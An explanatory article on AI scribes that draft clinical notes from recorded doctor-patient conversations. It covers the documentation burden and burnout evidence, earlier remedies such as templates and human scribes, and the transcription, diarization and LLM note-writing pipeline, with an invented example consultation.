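# AI scribes: generating clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations to reduce documentation work and burnout

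## Why clinical notes take so much of a clinician's day

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks, corrects and signs. These tools are also called ambient scribes or digital scribes, and in the UK they are usually called ambient voice technology. Well-known products include Abridge, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026), a review of research up to March 2026, describes them as among the most widely deployed uses of generative AI in health care.

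Doctors and other clinicians spend hours of each working day in the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patients' records, orders, results and messages. They do much of this work in the evening, and those who spend long evenings on it report more burnout. Hospitals and clinics adopted AI scribes to reduce this work. How much a scribe can help depends partly on the share of EHR work that is note-writing, which is between a third and two fifths in recent US figures.

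### What a note contains and who reads it

A clinical note is the written account of one encounter with a patient. Most outpatient notes follow the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). For a woman who has coughed for three weeks, the subjective part holds what she reports: a dry cough, no fever, and a new blood pressure tablet last month. Under objective, the clinician enters a normal temperature and clear lungs. The assessment is the clinician's judgment that the tablet probably causes the cough, and the plan is a different tablet and a phone call in four weeks. A colleague who took over the case could act on this short note.

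Real notes run longer because insurers, lawyers and patients may read them as well as colleagues. A US insurer pays for an office visit by either the time it took or its complexity, and the note has to show that complexity. For many years the criteria were arcane and stressful to document, according to *Well, How Did We Get Here?*, a review of the state of pediatric endocrinology. To show complexity, the clinician adds to the cough note the other diagnoses she considered, the old results she looked at and the risks of the new drug. A lawyer may read the note years later, so she also records what she did not find (no blood, no weight loss) and her advice to come back if breathing gets harder. Many patients now read their notes online, so she adds instructions for them in plain words.

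*Association of Electronic Health Record Design and Use Factors With Clinician Stress* (Kroth, Morioka-Douglas et al., 2019) surveyed 282 clinicians at three US institutions. Of these, 73% complained of notes geared toward billing instead of patient care, and 75% complained of "note bloat", meaning progress notes made needlessly long by cutting and pasting. Earlier research cited in *Behavioral Phenotypes in Electronic Health Record Use by Primary Care Providers* found that physicians who write longer notes do 39% more after-hours work in the EHR and finish fewer of their charts on the day of the visit.

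Writing a note during the visit is hard because typing competes with listening and examining, and clinicians often settle on the assessment and plan only in the last minutes, when the next patient is already waiting. Many therefore jot down fragments and finish the note later, partly from memory. Li, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, analyzed records of EHR use for 218,610 US physicians between 2019 and 2022. On average, the physicians completed 72.9% of their charts on the day of the visit. The median was 88%, so a minority of physicians with large backlogs pulled the average down. Rates differed widely by specialty, with the median obstetrician-gynecologist closing 92% of charts the same day and the median hematologist 54%.

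### From stopwatches to audit logs

*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) is the study that most later work cites. Observers followed 57 US physicians in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopedics for a total of 430 hours. The physicians spent 27.0% of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2% on the EHR and desk work, the source of the familiar "two hours of desk work for every hour with patients." Even in the examination room, they spent 37% of their time on the EHR and desk work. The practices had volunteered and had a reputation for performing well, so the figures may not describe an average clinic. The data on evening work come only from diaries kept by 21 physicians, who reported one to two hours of work a night.

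Audit logs let researchers measure clinicians' after-hours work without asking them to keep diaries. An audit log is the EHR's automatic record of who did what and when. Vendors built these logs so that hospitals could meet US privacy rules and catch staff who opened records without a reason, but researchers can also use the timestamps to add up the minutes a clinician spends in the note-writing part of the system (time in note) and the minutes that fall outside clinic hours (after-hours work, or "pajama time").

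Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017), in *Tethered to the EHR*, sorted three years of EHR logs from 142 family physicians in southern Wisconsin, more than 118 million events, into 15 kinds of task. A medical student then watched 14 of the physicians for 63 hours to check the sorting, and 5.9% of the event assignments needed correcting. A physician working full time spent 355 minutes per weekday in the EHR, counting 86 minutes of work done before 8 am, after 6 pm or at the weekend. Documentation took 84 minutes, and the inbox, where patients' messages, test results and refill requests arrive, took just as long.

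EHR logs record clicks and keystrokes, so every study that uses them needs a rule for how long a pause still counts as work. Arndt and colleagues stopped counting after 90 seconds without activity. Most recent studies use Signal, a data platform from the EHR vendor Epic, which stops counting after five seconds without activity and so misses much of the time clinicians spend reading or thinking. Studies also define "after hours" differently. Signal counts the clinic day from half an hour before the first appointment to half an hour after the last one, whatever the time of day. Comparing minutes across studies without checking these rules can make differences in measurement look like trends.

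*National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) used Signal data on 200,081 US physicians from November 2021 to April 2022. It scaled the results to eight hours of scheduled appointments to make part-time and full-time physicians comparable. For every eight hours of appointments, physicians spent 5.8 hours in the EHR, including 2.3 on documentation. Of the 5.8 hours, 1.2 fell outside clinic hours on days with appointments and 1.3 on days without any. Primary care physicians spent 7.3 hours in the EHR and orthopedic surgeons 3.3. In a more recent multi-site study of 8,600 clinicians, those in primary care spent about an hour in the EHR per hour of clinical care before anyone used an AI scribe, according to NEJM Clinician.

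Physicians' own estimates tend to be higher than the logged times. In a 2019 national survey, physicians who used EHRs estimated that they spent 1.84 hours a day on documentation outside working hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians spending nearly 2 hours a day on EHR tasks outside work*. Some of the gap may come from exaggeration, and some must come from the five-second rule.

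Most of this research is American, and US billing rules make notes longer, but the problem exists elsewhere. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* found that 71 specialists in Alberta, Canada, had 24 to 40 minutes of pajama time per clinic day, depending on the group. The headline figure of *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* is that doctors in training spend four hours on administration for every hour with patients. In that study, doctors who wrote on paper spent 37.3% of their time on tasks that needed neither a patient nor a doctor, compared with 44.1% for those with electronic systems.

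Primary care physicians are spending more time in the EHR, but their time on notes has barely grown. In *More Tethered to the EHR*, Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2024) followed 141 primary care physicians at one Wisconsin health system from May 2019 to March 2023, using the same measures throughout. Per eight scheduled hours, total EHR time rose by 28.4 minutes. Time on orders rose by 23.1 minutes and time on the inbox by 14.0. Time on notes rose by 2.9 minutes, or 2.3%, and that increase was not statistically significant when the researchers scaled the data by working week instead. Nationally, primary care physicians' EHR time rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week between 2019 and 2022, according to Epocrates' *EHR workload surge persists post COVID-19* (2025).

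### One clinic day in minutes

In the last year covered by *More Tethered to the EHR*, primary care physicians saw an average of 15.1 patients per eight hours of appointments, or one every 32 minutes. The table divides their average EHR time by that number of visits.

| EHR task | Minutes per eight scheduled hours | Minutes per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 127.5 | 8.4 |
| Inbox | 71.4 | 4.7 |
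| Reading the chart | 62.6 | 4.1 |
| Orders | 62.4 | 4.1 |
| Everything else | 67.4 | 4.5 |
| Total | 391.3 | 25.9 |

The 8.4 minutes per note is slightly higher than the time spent on a visit note, because physicians also write notes on phone calls. Daily note time also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 78.5 minutes, so some physicians in the group spent well over three hours a day on notes and others spent less than one.

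Of the 391 minutes, 84 fell outside clinic hours on days with appointments and 82 on days without them, which leaves about 225 minutes during clinic hours. Subtracting those from the 480 minutes of appointments gives the physician about 17 minutes per patient when she is not actively using the computer. The actual figure is slightly higher because Signal counts the half hours before and after appointments as clinic hours.

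Physicians most want the 84 evening minutes back, but notes probably take up a third of them or less. In the 2017 Wisconsin logs, documentation took 20 of the 86 after-hours minutes (23%), the inbox took 22, and reading charts and other medical review took 28. If notes take between 23% of the evening, as they did then, and 33%, their share of all EHR time in the newer data, they account for 20 to 27 of the 84 minutes. A tool that halved the time per note would then free about 64 minutes per clinic day, but only 10 to 14 of them in the evening. The evening gain would be larger if the physician used the freed daytime minutes to clear the inbox before going home, and smaller if the clinic booked another patient into them.

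### Burnout and what goes with it

Burnout is a work-related state usually described as a combination of emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a cold or distant attitude to patients) and a reduced sense of personal accomplishment. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, but they disagree on how many of the three a person must have to count as burned out. *Evaluating the Prevalence of Burnout Among Health Care Professionals* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 32 one-time surveys, in which 22% to 55% of staff were burned out, and found an average of 40.4%. That is the rate of burnout from any cause among people who work with EHRs, not the rate of burnout caused by EHRs.

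The same review gives the most often quoted figure for the link between documentation and burnout. Across five further studies with 27,784 participants, those who did more EHR work outside hours had 2.43 times the odds of burnout. If 25% of clinicians who did less after-hours work were burned out, this odds ratio would mean that about 45% of those who did more were too, which is a large difference but less than 2.43 times the risk. However, 25,018 of the participants (90%) came from a single survey, which compared physicians who charted more than six hours a week after hours with the rest. Another of the five studies looked at working weeks of over 70 hours rather than EHR time. None of the five described the people who did not respond.

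The direction of cause is also unclear. Long evenings at the computer could exhaust physicians, exhausted physicians could write more slowly and leave more work for the evening, or having too many patients could cause both problems. Shah, De Arrigunaga and colleagues (2024), in *Cumulated time to chart closure*, found that the time clinicians take to close their charts is also associated with burnout, and the same three explanations could apply.

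Kroth and colleagues tried to separate the EHR's effect on burnout from that of the rest of the job. Nine complaints about the EHR, among them excessive data entry, slow response and note bloat, together explained 6.8% of the variation in burnout among their respondents. The complaint most closely associated with burnout was about notes written for billing. Adding working conditions such as a chaotic office and poor control over workload raised the explained variation to 36.2%, and the EHR complaints no longer predicted burnout. This is decent evidence that the EHR is a minor cause, but it is weaker than it looks because the fuller model also included EHR time at home and symptoms that clinicians blamed on the EHR, such as pain, poor sleep and anxiety. If the EHR causes burnout by disrupting sleep, adjusting for poor sleep hides that effect. The 44% response rate also weakens the evidence.

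Comparing specialties gives another reason for doubt. Infectious disease physicians had the highest EHR time in the national data, 8.4 hours per eight scheduled hours. They also had the lowest burnout rate, 23.3%, in the American Medical Association's survey for 2025, according to its *Physician burnout rates are falling, specialty gaps remain*. Nephrologists had the third-highest EHR time and the second-lowest burnout rate. Hospital work may inflate the EHR time per clinic hour for infectious disease physicians, who average under ten clinic visits a week. Li and colleagues left them out of their analysis because they have so few visits.

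The share of physicians with at least one symptom of burnout fell from 48.2% in 2023 to 43.2% in 2024 and 41.9% in 2025, as Berg (2026) reported for the AMA in *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%*. But the share who spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR outside working hours rose from 20.9% in 2023 to 22.5% in 2024, according to Berg (2025), in *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*. Physicians named poor EHR systems as a source of stress, along with thin staffing, distrust of leadership and administrative tasks.

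Besides notes, the inbox may be the computer task that adds most to a clinician's workload. Sinsky, Shanafelt and Ripp (2022), in *The Electronic Health Record Inbox*, call it a never-ending second job after hours. Annual portal messages rose from 0.99 per patient in 2020 to 2.5 in 2025, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. An AI scribe that listens to visits doesn't help clinicians answer these messages.

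Control over the schedule also matters, and the evidence for this is closer to an experiment. One large clinic network in the western United States reserved one appointment slot per half-day for EHR work, without giving physicians a faster way to write notes. Researchers compared its internists with those of a control network, 130 physicians in all. Physicians Practice (2025) reported that after-hours charting and weekend inbox work fell sharply, with a modest and temporary dip in productivity.

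### Templates, copying, dictation and human scribes

Before AI scribes, clinics tried several ways to speed up note-writing. The cheapest is the template, a pre-written note with blanks and default phrases that lets a clinician enter the findings of a full normal examination with one click. Arndt and colleagues observed in 2017 that templates made some physicians faster, but that the notes were often worse than dictated ones. Default phrases also record normal findings even if nobody checked for them.

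Clinicians also copy notes forward, pasting the previous note into today's and editing what has changed. This saves typing, but old text piles up and bloats the notes, so whoever reads the chart next has more to get through. In the 2017 logs, the family physicians spent 60 minutes a day reading earlier notes and 84 minutes writing new material.

Dictation lets the physician speak the note to a transcriptionist or speech recognition software. Many people speak faster than they type, but the physician still has to compose the whole note, usually after the patient has left. Arndt and colleagues' health system used its logs to find physicians who might benefit and offered them both kinds of dictation. Few used either regularly during the six weeks of observation.

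Human scribes also compose the note. A scribe, often a student hoping to enter medical school, follows the clinician, writes the note during the visit and leaves it for the clinician to check and sign. Scribes first became common in emergency departments, where the documentation burden is especially visible. Wolfe and Welsh cite a study in which emergency physicians spent 43% of their time on data entry and 28% with patients, and made nearly 4,000 mouse clicks in a busy ten-hour shift.

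The best-known result comes from a scribe program that Hess and colleagues studied in 2015 in two emergency departments with about 70 clinicians. According to Wolfe and Welsh, documentation fell from 44% of the shift to 28%, which would be about an hour and a half less on a ten-hour shift. Time in direct contact with patients rose from 37% to 48% of the shift, so roughly two thirds of the freed time went to patients. Billable work per hour rose 5.5%, and patients stayed no longer even though 5% more of them came. The study compared the departments before and after scribes arrived, without a control group, so other changes in the same period could account for part of the gain.

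Later evidence is more modest. A 2021 review of 20 emergency medicine studies, summarized by Wolfe and Welsh, estimated with low certainty that a scribe lets a physician see about one more patient per ten-hour shift. It found no data on the quality of scribes' notes or on medical errors. In outpatient care, a national study found higher productivity and less EHR work when other team members helped with documentation, according to UCSF's *Nation's First Large-Scale Study Evaluates Impact of Team-Based Documentation*.

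The main problem with human scribes is cost. Employers have to hire, train and supervise them, and studies seldom report these expenses in full. Many scribes leave for medical school within a year or two. Each scribe also works with one clinician at a time, so covering 500 physicians on duty at a hospital would take 500 scribes.

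## Turning a recorded consultation into a draft note

An AI scribe does the human scribe's job in software, so one installation can serve hundreds of clinicians at once. A microphone records the visit, a speech recognition program turns the recording into text, and another program labels who said what. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text, then selects the clinically relevant content and writes the sections of the note, which go into the EHR. Kuhn (2026) stresses in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that each step works only from the output of the step before it. If the microphone misses a word, no later step can recover it from the audio, and the LLM may fill the gap with something plausible.

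Vendors rarely publish how their products carry out these steps, but the developers of Berta, an open-source scribe from the Canadian province of Alberta, do. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page for recording, a speech recognizer and an LLM. A hospital can replace the recognizer or the LLM without changing the rest. Alberta Health Services, the provincial health authority, runs a closed-source scribe named Jenkins. Overlapping teams wrote Berta and Jenkins in parallel, and the two share some code.

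| Part | Options in Berta | What Alberta used in its pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Browser on a computer or phone | The same |
| Speech recognition | WhisperX, Whisper or Parakeet on the hospital's own machines; Amazon Transcribe in the cloud | WhisperX |
| Writing the note | Local models, or commercial ones through OpenAI or Amazon | OpenAI's GPT-4o in a private cloud |
| Transfer to the EHR | Copy and paste | Copy and paste |

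Local models keep patients' conversations inside the hospital, but the hospital needs hardware and staff to run the models. A modular design makes it easy to change models. After the pilot, Alberta switched from GPT-4o to mainly Anthropic's Claude models by changing the configuration.

### A consultation in eleven lines

The invented consultation below again involves the woman whose blood pressure tablet, lisinopril, made her cough. Amlodipine and losartan are also blood pressure drugs, and amlodipine can make the ankles swell. A phone on the desk records the visit.

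| Line | Speaker | Words spoken | What reaches the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | So the cough is still there? | Correct |
| 2 | Patient | Three weeks now. It's dry, nothing comes up. | Correct |
| 3 | Doctor | Any fever? | Correct words, but labeled as the patient's |
| 4 | Patient | No. | Nothing |
| 5 | Doctor | Are you allergic to any medicines? | Correct |
| 6 | Patient | Sulfa drugs. I got a rash. | Nothing: she coughs and turns away as she answers |
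| 7 | Doctor | Okay. Your chest sounds clear. | Correct |
| 8 | Patient | My sister has asthma. Could it be that? | Correct |
| 9 | Doctor | I think it's the lisinopril. We'll stop that and start amlodipine. | Correct |
| 10 | Patient | My ankles already swell by the evening. | Correct |
| 11 | Doctor | Then not amlodipine. We'll go with losartan fifty milligrams once a day. I'll ring you in four weeks. | Correct |

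After line 10 the doctor presses the patient's shin, sees that her finger leaves a slight dent, and makes no remark about it.

### Recording the room

Most scribes record through the microphone of a phone, tablet or laptop. Some products store the whole recording before they process it, and others process the sound as it arrives. A stored recording lets the software run again after a fault and lets a clinician check a doubtful passage. Processing the sound as it arrives can avoid keeping a recording of a private conversation. Alberta stores the recordings under the law that covers its other clinical records, but physicians can delete them, and they deleted 17% of the pilot's sessions. Berta's first prototype did not handle long recordings reliably, and the team had to rebuild its user interface.

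When this step fails, it is typically because nobody said the important thing aloud. A microphone can't pick up a physical finding like the dent in the patient's shin. Kuhn lists gestures, side conversations and unspoken reasoning among the other things that get lost, and advises clinicians to say important findings aloud. In this case, the clinician could have said, "Your ankles are a little swollen."

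Current AI scribes seem to handle steady background noise better than extra voices. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and rated all six excellent at leaving out background noise. Only two were excellent at handling interruptions. None was excellent at handling several speakers, and two were poor.

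### Speech recognition and the word error rate

A speech recognizer finds the most probable sequence of words, given the sound and the language patterns it learned in training. Where the sound is unclear, it relies more on those patterns, so its errors tend to be real words that fit the sentence.

The standard measure of a recognizer's accuracy is the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording by hand, and a program counts the changes that separate the two texts:

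word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The doctor's instruction in line 11, "We'll go with losartan fifty milligrams once a day", has nine words. If one recognizer produces "we'll go with lisinopril fifty milligrams once a day", it has made one substitution, for a word error rate of 1/9, or 11%. If another produces "we will go with losartan fifty milligrams a day", it has made one substitution ("we" for "we'll"), one insertion ("will") and one deletion ("once"), for a rate of 3/9, or 33%. The second transcript's errors are harmless, but the first transcript, with a third of the error rate, records the doctor as putting the patient back on the drug that made her cough.

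Scoring programs usually standardize the wording of both texts before counting errors. A program that expands "we'll" to "we will" counts one error in ten words in each transcript, or 10%. Studies do this differently, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their error rates.

The same thing happens over a whole visit. In the example, the patient and doctor speak 78 words and the transcript omits seven, a word error rate of 9%. Those seven words are the only answers about fever and allergies.

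Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, found that clinical terms were only 2.7% of the words in PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock primary care consultations. A speech recognizer could therefore get every clinical term wrong and still have an error rate of about 2.7%, if it got everything else right. Behling instead reduces both the reference transcript and the recognizer's transcript to a fixed list of 19,373 drug, diagnosis, symptom and injury terms, and computes the error rate on those. Each multi-word term is one unit, so "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" counts as a full error. On PriMock57, a small version of OpenAI's recognizer Whisper had an error rate of 19.1% overall and 23.4% on the listed terms. The list has no section for laboratory tests or bacteria, and it counts everyday words such as "pain" and "water" wherever they occur.

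A speech recognizer with a lower overall word error rate can be the worse choice if it loses more clinical phrases. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) tested several recognizers on degraded audio of cancer team meetings. WhisperX had a higher word error rate than Parakeet (41% against 37%) but preserved more of the clinical phrases (60% against 52%).

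In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians read 298 mistranscribed remarks by patients and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The word error rate only weakly separated the harmless errors from the serious ones, and more elaborate measures of textual similarity did little better. In one example, the transcript turns "is" into "isn't" in a sentence about bleeding, which changes one word and reverses the meaning. The clinicians agreed with each other on 79% of the ratings, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. The sample deliberately left out perfect transcripts and included extra bad ones, so it doesn't show how common dangerous errors are.

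Hospitals and vendors also have to choose between general and medical speech recognizers. MedASR is a small open model trained on about 5,000 hours of physicians' dictation. *MedASR* (2026) reports that it beat Whisper and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on dictation in four specialties. Behling then ran it on the mock consultations, where its overall error rate was 42.8%, about twice that of small general models, and its error rate on medical terms was no better than theirs. A model trained on dictation, in which one person speaks to a machine in complete phrases, does not carry over well to two people talking.

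Reported error rates for transcribing conversation vary widely. In *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*, Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026) tested 29 speech recognizers on four staged German consultations from YouTube. The best, a commercial service from AssemblyAI, got 3.0% of words wrong. Voxtral Small, which a hospital could run on its own machines, got 7.1% wrong, a distilled version of Whisper large-v3 got 12.6% wrong, and older and smaller models got more than 20% wrong. Professional human transcribers get around 6% wrong, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider health care.

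Speech recognition is harder in real clinics. Brake and Schaaf (2024), in *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations*, tested a recognizer built for medical conversation on 115 real visits to 23 physicians. It got 31.4% of the doctors' words wrong and 47.3% of the patients'. The transcripts left out 27% of the patients' words, which accounted for more than half of the errors on their speech. Recognizers have improved since, but four acted dialogues can't show by how much, so a vendor's error rate means little unless you know what kind of recording it was measured on.

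Developers can also correct transcripts afterwards. In *MedSpeak* (2026), researchers had an LLM correct transcripts of spoken exam questions using a database of medical terms that sound alike. The largest gains were in anatomy and virology, where the error rate was only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower than with the next-best method. Supplying local vocabulary is simpler. The Alberta team's preprint, *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026), mentions the names of facilities, physicians and Indigenous communities, which are probably rare in any general model's training data.

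### Patients whose words go missing

Speech recognizers make more errors with some patients than with others. Wolfe and Welsh summarize the best-known study, from 2020, in which researchers ran recorded interviews through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. More than a fifth of the Black speakers' recordings produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the White speakers'. The researchers traced the gap to the part of the software that models sound, and the error rate rose with the density of dialect features in a person's speech. These were interviews, not medical visits, but *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports a similar gap in a later study of home nursing, where one Amazon system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for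 White patients. Both studies tested recognizers alone, so they don't show whether a good LLM would correct some of the errors when it writes the note or make them harder to notice.

Accents affect transcription in other languages too. One of the four German dialogues had a doctor with a foreign accent, and another had a patient with a strong regional dialect. Whisper's error rate rose clearly with these accents, while the leading commercial service's stayed steady.

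Speech disorders are common among the people who see doctors most. Up to 40% of stroke survivors have trouble communicating, according to *SONIVA database*. *Transforming Speech-Language Pathology with AI* reports that speech recognizers made more errors when people with speech disorders were conversing than when they were reading aloud. Adding conversational samples to the training data markedly improved recognition. *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants* notes that Whisper and similar systems often "correct away" repetitions, wrong words and pauses. A neurologist who suspects dementia needs a record of them because they are diagnostic evidence.

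Short answers are easily misrecognized, whoever is speaking, and they make up much of a medical history. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports recognition errors for more than 94% of brief "yes/no" cues. That rate can hardly hold for every system, but a lone "no" is hard to recognize because it lasts a fraction of a second and has no neighboring words to provide context.

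When an interpreter takes part, the recording contains the same content in two languages, and the two versions sometimes differ. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five Spanish-English consultations containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Medical students acted them out, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Eleven of the errors appeared in one scribe's notes and twelve in the other's. Errors in relaying the patient's words appeared far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in relaying the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10).

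The individual cases are more informative than the rates, which come from a small scripted sample. One patient told the interpreter about poor hearing and a ringing in the ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one scribe then recorded "no other hearing problems." In another scene, the interpreter left out a wheeze, but the scribe with explicit Spanish support picked it up from the patient's own words. When a doctor advised Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter told the patient every four, both notes recorded six, which was correct as the doctor's advice but hid what the patient had been told.

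Some hospitals design their scribes for several languages from the start. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes Singapore General Hospital's in-house scribe, which labels the speaker and language of each word and passes the mixed-language transcript to GPT-4o without translating it first. Experience with routine multilingual use elsewhere is limited. Wolfe and Welsh note that emergency physicians mostly use scribes in less urgent visits without interpreters.

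### Deciding who spoke

Diarization means dividing a recording by speaker. It is usually measured by the diarization error rate, which is the total time the software misses speech, assigns it to the wrong person or marks speech where there is none, divided by the total speaking time. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems on 196.6 hours of conversation in several languages. The best system had an error rate of 11.2%, and the best open-source system had 13.3%. Missed speech was the largest source of error.

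Software has more trouble telling who is speaking in medical visits than in ordinary conversation because turns are short and people interrupt each other. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) found higher error rates in clinical conversations than in general ones. Further training on African-accented speech halved the overall error rate, but the rate was still higher for clinical conversations.

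Developers can separate speakers by the sound of their voices, by what they say, or by both. Voices give only anonymous labels (speaker A, speaker B), so the software still has to work out which one is the doctor. What each speaker says helps identify them. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) uses a prompt that tells an LLM to treat technical language as a sign of the clinician and personal experience as a sign of the patient, and to look at the five sentences before and after each one.

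Combining voice-based speaker labeling with LLM review works better than using voices alone. In *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025), LLM review of the labels cut a voice-based system's error rate on real clinician-patient conversations from 21.1% to 16.2%. Most of the gain came from a drop in speech assigned to the wrong person, from 7.9% to 2.8%. Missed speech stayed at about 9%, since an LLM can move words in a transcript between speakers but can't recover words missing from it.

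The example has one error of each kind. The software attached "Any fever?" to the patient's previous remark. An LLM could correct that, because doctors ask that question and patients seldom do, but her "No" is lost from the transcript. Some systems skip diarization. Brake and Schaaf's recognizer produced one unbroken paragraph, and the note-writing model had to infer who was speaking. Skipping diarization removes a step that can fail, but also the speaker labels a clinician would need to check a doubtful line.

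### From picked sentences to prompted models

The software next has to leave out the small talk and turn the rest into a note. Around 2020 to 2022, several research groups split this job between two models. One picked out the sentences that belonged in a note, and the other rewrote them section by section. These pipelines were easy to inspect because people could read the list of selected sentences, and the second model had less text to handle. But a sentence the first model missed could not reach the note, and a selected sentence could be misleading out of context. In the example, lines 9 and 11 both name a treatment. A model that rewrites them separately could easily write that both amlodipine and losartan were prescribed.

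Other groups fine-tuned a single model, which means that they took a model already trained on general text and continued its training on pairs of conversations and notes. Such a model produces the note one word (or piece of a word) at a time:

P(note | conversation) = P(word 1 | conversation) × P(word 2 | conversation, word 1) × ...

Training adjusts the model to make the notes clinicians actually wrote as probable as possible. The model takes in the whole conversation, so it can learn that "then not amlodipine" cancels line 9. The same training explains fabrication, which is when a note includes something the consultation does not support. Notes nearly always have a line for allergies. If the transcript contains a question about allergies but no answer, the most probable continuation is whatever the training notes usually had there.

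Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinical Note Generation from Complex Doctor-Patient Conversation*, used 1,200 simulated consultations with notes, in which penicillin accounted for 82.6% of the allergies. Because a model trained on this data could write a penicillin allergy whatever the patient said, they had GPT-4 replace the allergies in the dialogues with random selections from a list of 30.

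The turning point was a 2023 competition called MEDIQA-Chat, in which research teams wrote notes from the same set of doctor-patient conversations. Giorgi, Toma and colleagues (2023), in *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023*, entered two systems. The first was LED, a model designed for long texts, which they fine-tuned on the 67 training conversations. The second was GPT-4, which they gave no further training, only a short instruction to write a clinical note and not to make anything up. The prompt also included up to three example notes, which a program retrieved from the training conversations most similar to the new one. GPT-4 came first and LED second.

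The team tested the models on 20 further conversations and averaged three automatic scores for similarity to the clinician's own note. GPT-4 scored 52.2 without examples, about 57 with randomly chosen example notes and 60.8 with notes from similar conversations. The fine-tuned model scored 57.9. One example worked as well as three, and notes alone worked slightly better than notes with their conversations. The researchers concluded that the examples mainly conveyed the expected structure, style and length.

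Three resident physicians then compared the human, LED and GPT-4 notes for each of the 20 conversations without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the human note in 48% of cases, GPT-4's in 50% and LED's in 2%. LED clearly did worst, but the draw between GPT-4 and the clinicians is much less clear because it depends on one rater. A cardiac surgery resident preferred GPT-4 in 14 of 19 decided cases, while the two family medicine residents together chose the human note in 18 of 29 and GPT-4's in 10. All three raters were co-authors, though they had not worked with the model before. The team had also used the same 20 conversations to pick its best setup.

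Even so, the result changed how developers build scribes. A general model given a few example notes had outperformed a purpose-built one, and a prompt is far easier to change than a trained model. The main argument for purpose-built models was privacy. The researchers could run LED on their own machines, but their GPT-4 setup did not comply with US health privacy law. Private cloud versions of commercial models, such as the one Alberta used, have since weakened that argument.

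### How current systems shape the draft

Recent scribes such as Berta and Singapore's give an LLM the full transcript with instructions and a template for the type of note. The older step of picking out content has come back as an aid to the LLM. Li, Wu and colleagues had one model mark each symptom and disease in the conversation as present, absent, in the family or unknown, then fed the marks to the model that wrote the note. In the example, cough and ankle swelling would be marked present, asthma in the family and fever unknown. These marks would stop the draft from attributing the sister's asthma to the patient. They do not cover allergies or treatments, so they would not help with the missing answer or the canceled drug.

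A developer can have the LLM write the whole note in one pass or run it once per section. Separate runs allow different instructions for each part, such as a narrative for the history and a terse list for the plan. But the sections may then be inconsistent. For example, the history could mention ankle swelling while the plan prescribes amlodipine, which can cause it.

**Personal style.** Clinicians complain about drafts that are too long or don't sound like them. There are several ways to adapt drafts to a clinician's style. The simplest is a template that the clinician edits, as 42% of the physicians in Alberta's pilot did at least once. Another is to use the WangLab method with the clinician's own earlier notes as the examples in the prompt.

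Brake and Schaaf built each physician's preferences into the model. They trained it on about 21,000 orthopedic visits and gave each of the 62 physicians an embedding, a list of 768 numbers adjusted during training to capture that physician's habits. For a new physician, the program tried all 62 embeddings on 20 of the physician's visits and kept the one that produced notes closest to the real ones. With the best setup for each section, word-pair overlap with the physician's real notes rose by 14% for the history, 51% for the assessment and plan, and 89% for the physical examination.

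There is some reason to doubt that ranking. The examination section gained most because it is full of standard phrases that nobody says aloud, such as "alert and oriented." Brake and Schaaf also describe shorthand that only someone who knows the doctor would understand. "Three month populate Smith check" meant that the patient would see a particular nurse practitioner in three months. It is useful for a system to learn this shorthand, but if it also learns that a physician's notes usually report a normal examination, the old problem with default phrases in templates returns.

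**The existing record.** A scribe with access to the chart can use the patient's medicines, diagnoses and earlier results. It could match an unclear drug name to the medication list, and in the example it might find the sulfa allergy from an earlier visit. But old information could enter the new note as if the patient had said it today, and an outdated allergy list would produce an error stated as fact. A careful design marks where the information came from ("sulfa drugs, from the record; today's answer inaudible"). Berta doesn't yet use the record. Vaid and colleagues list the patient's history as a possible future input.

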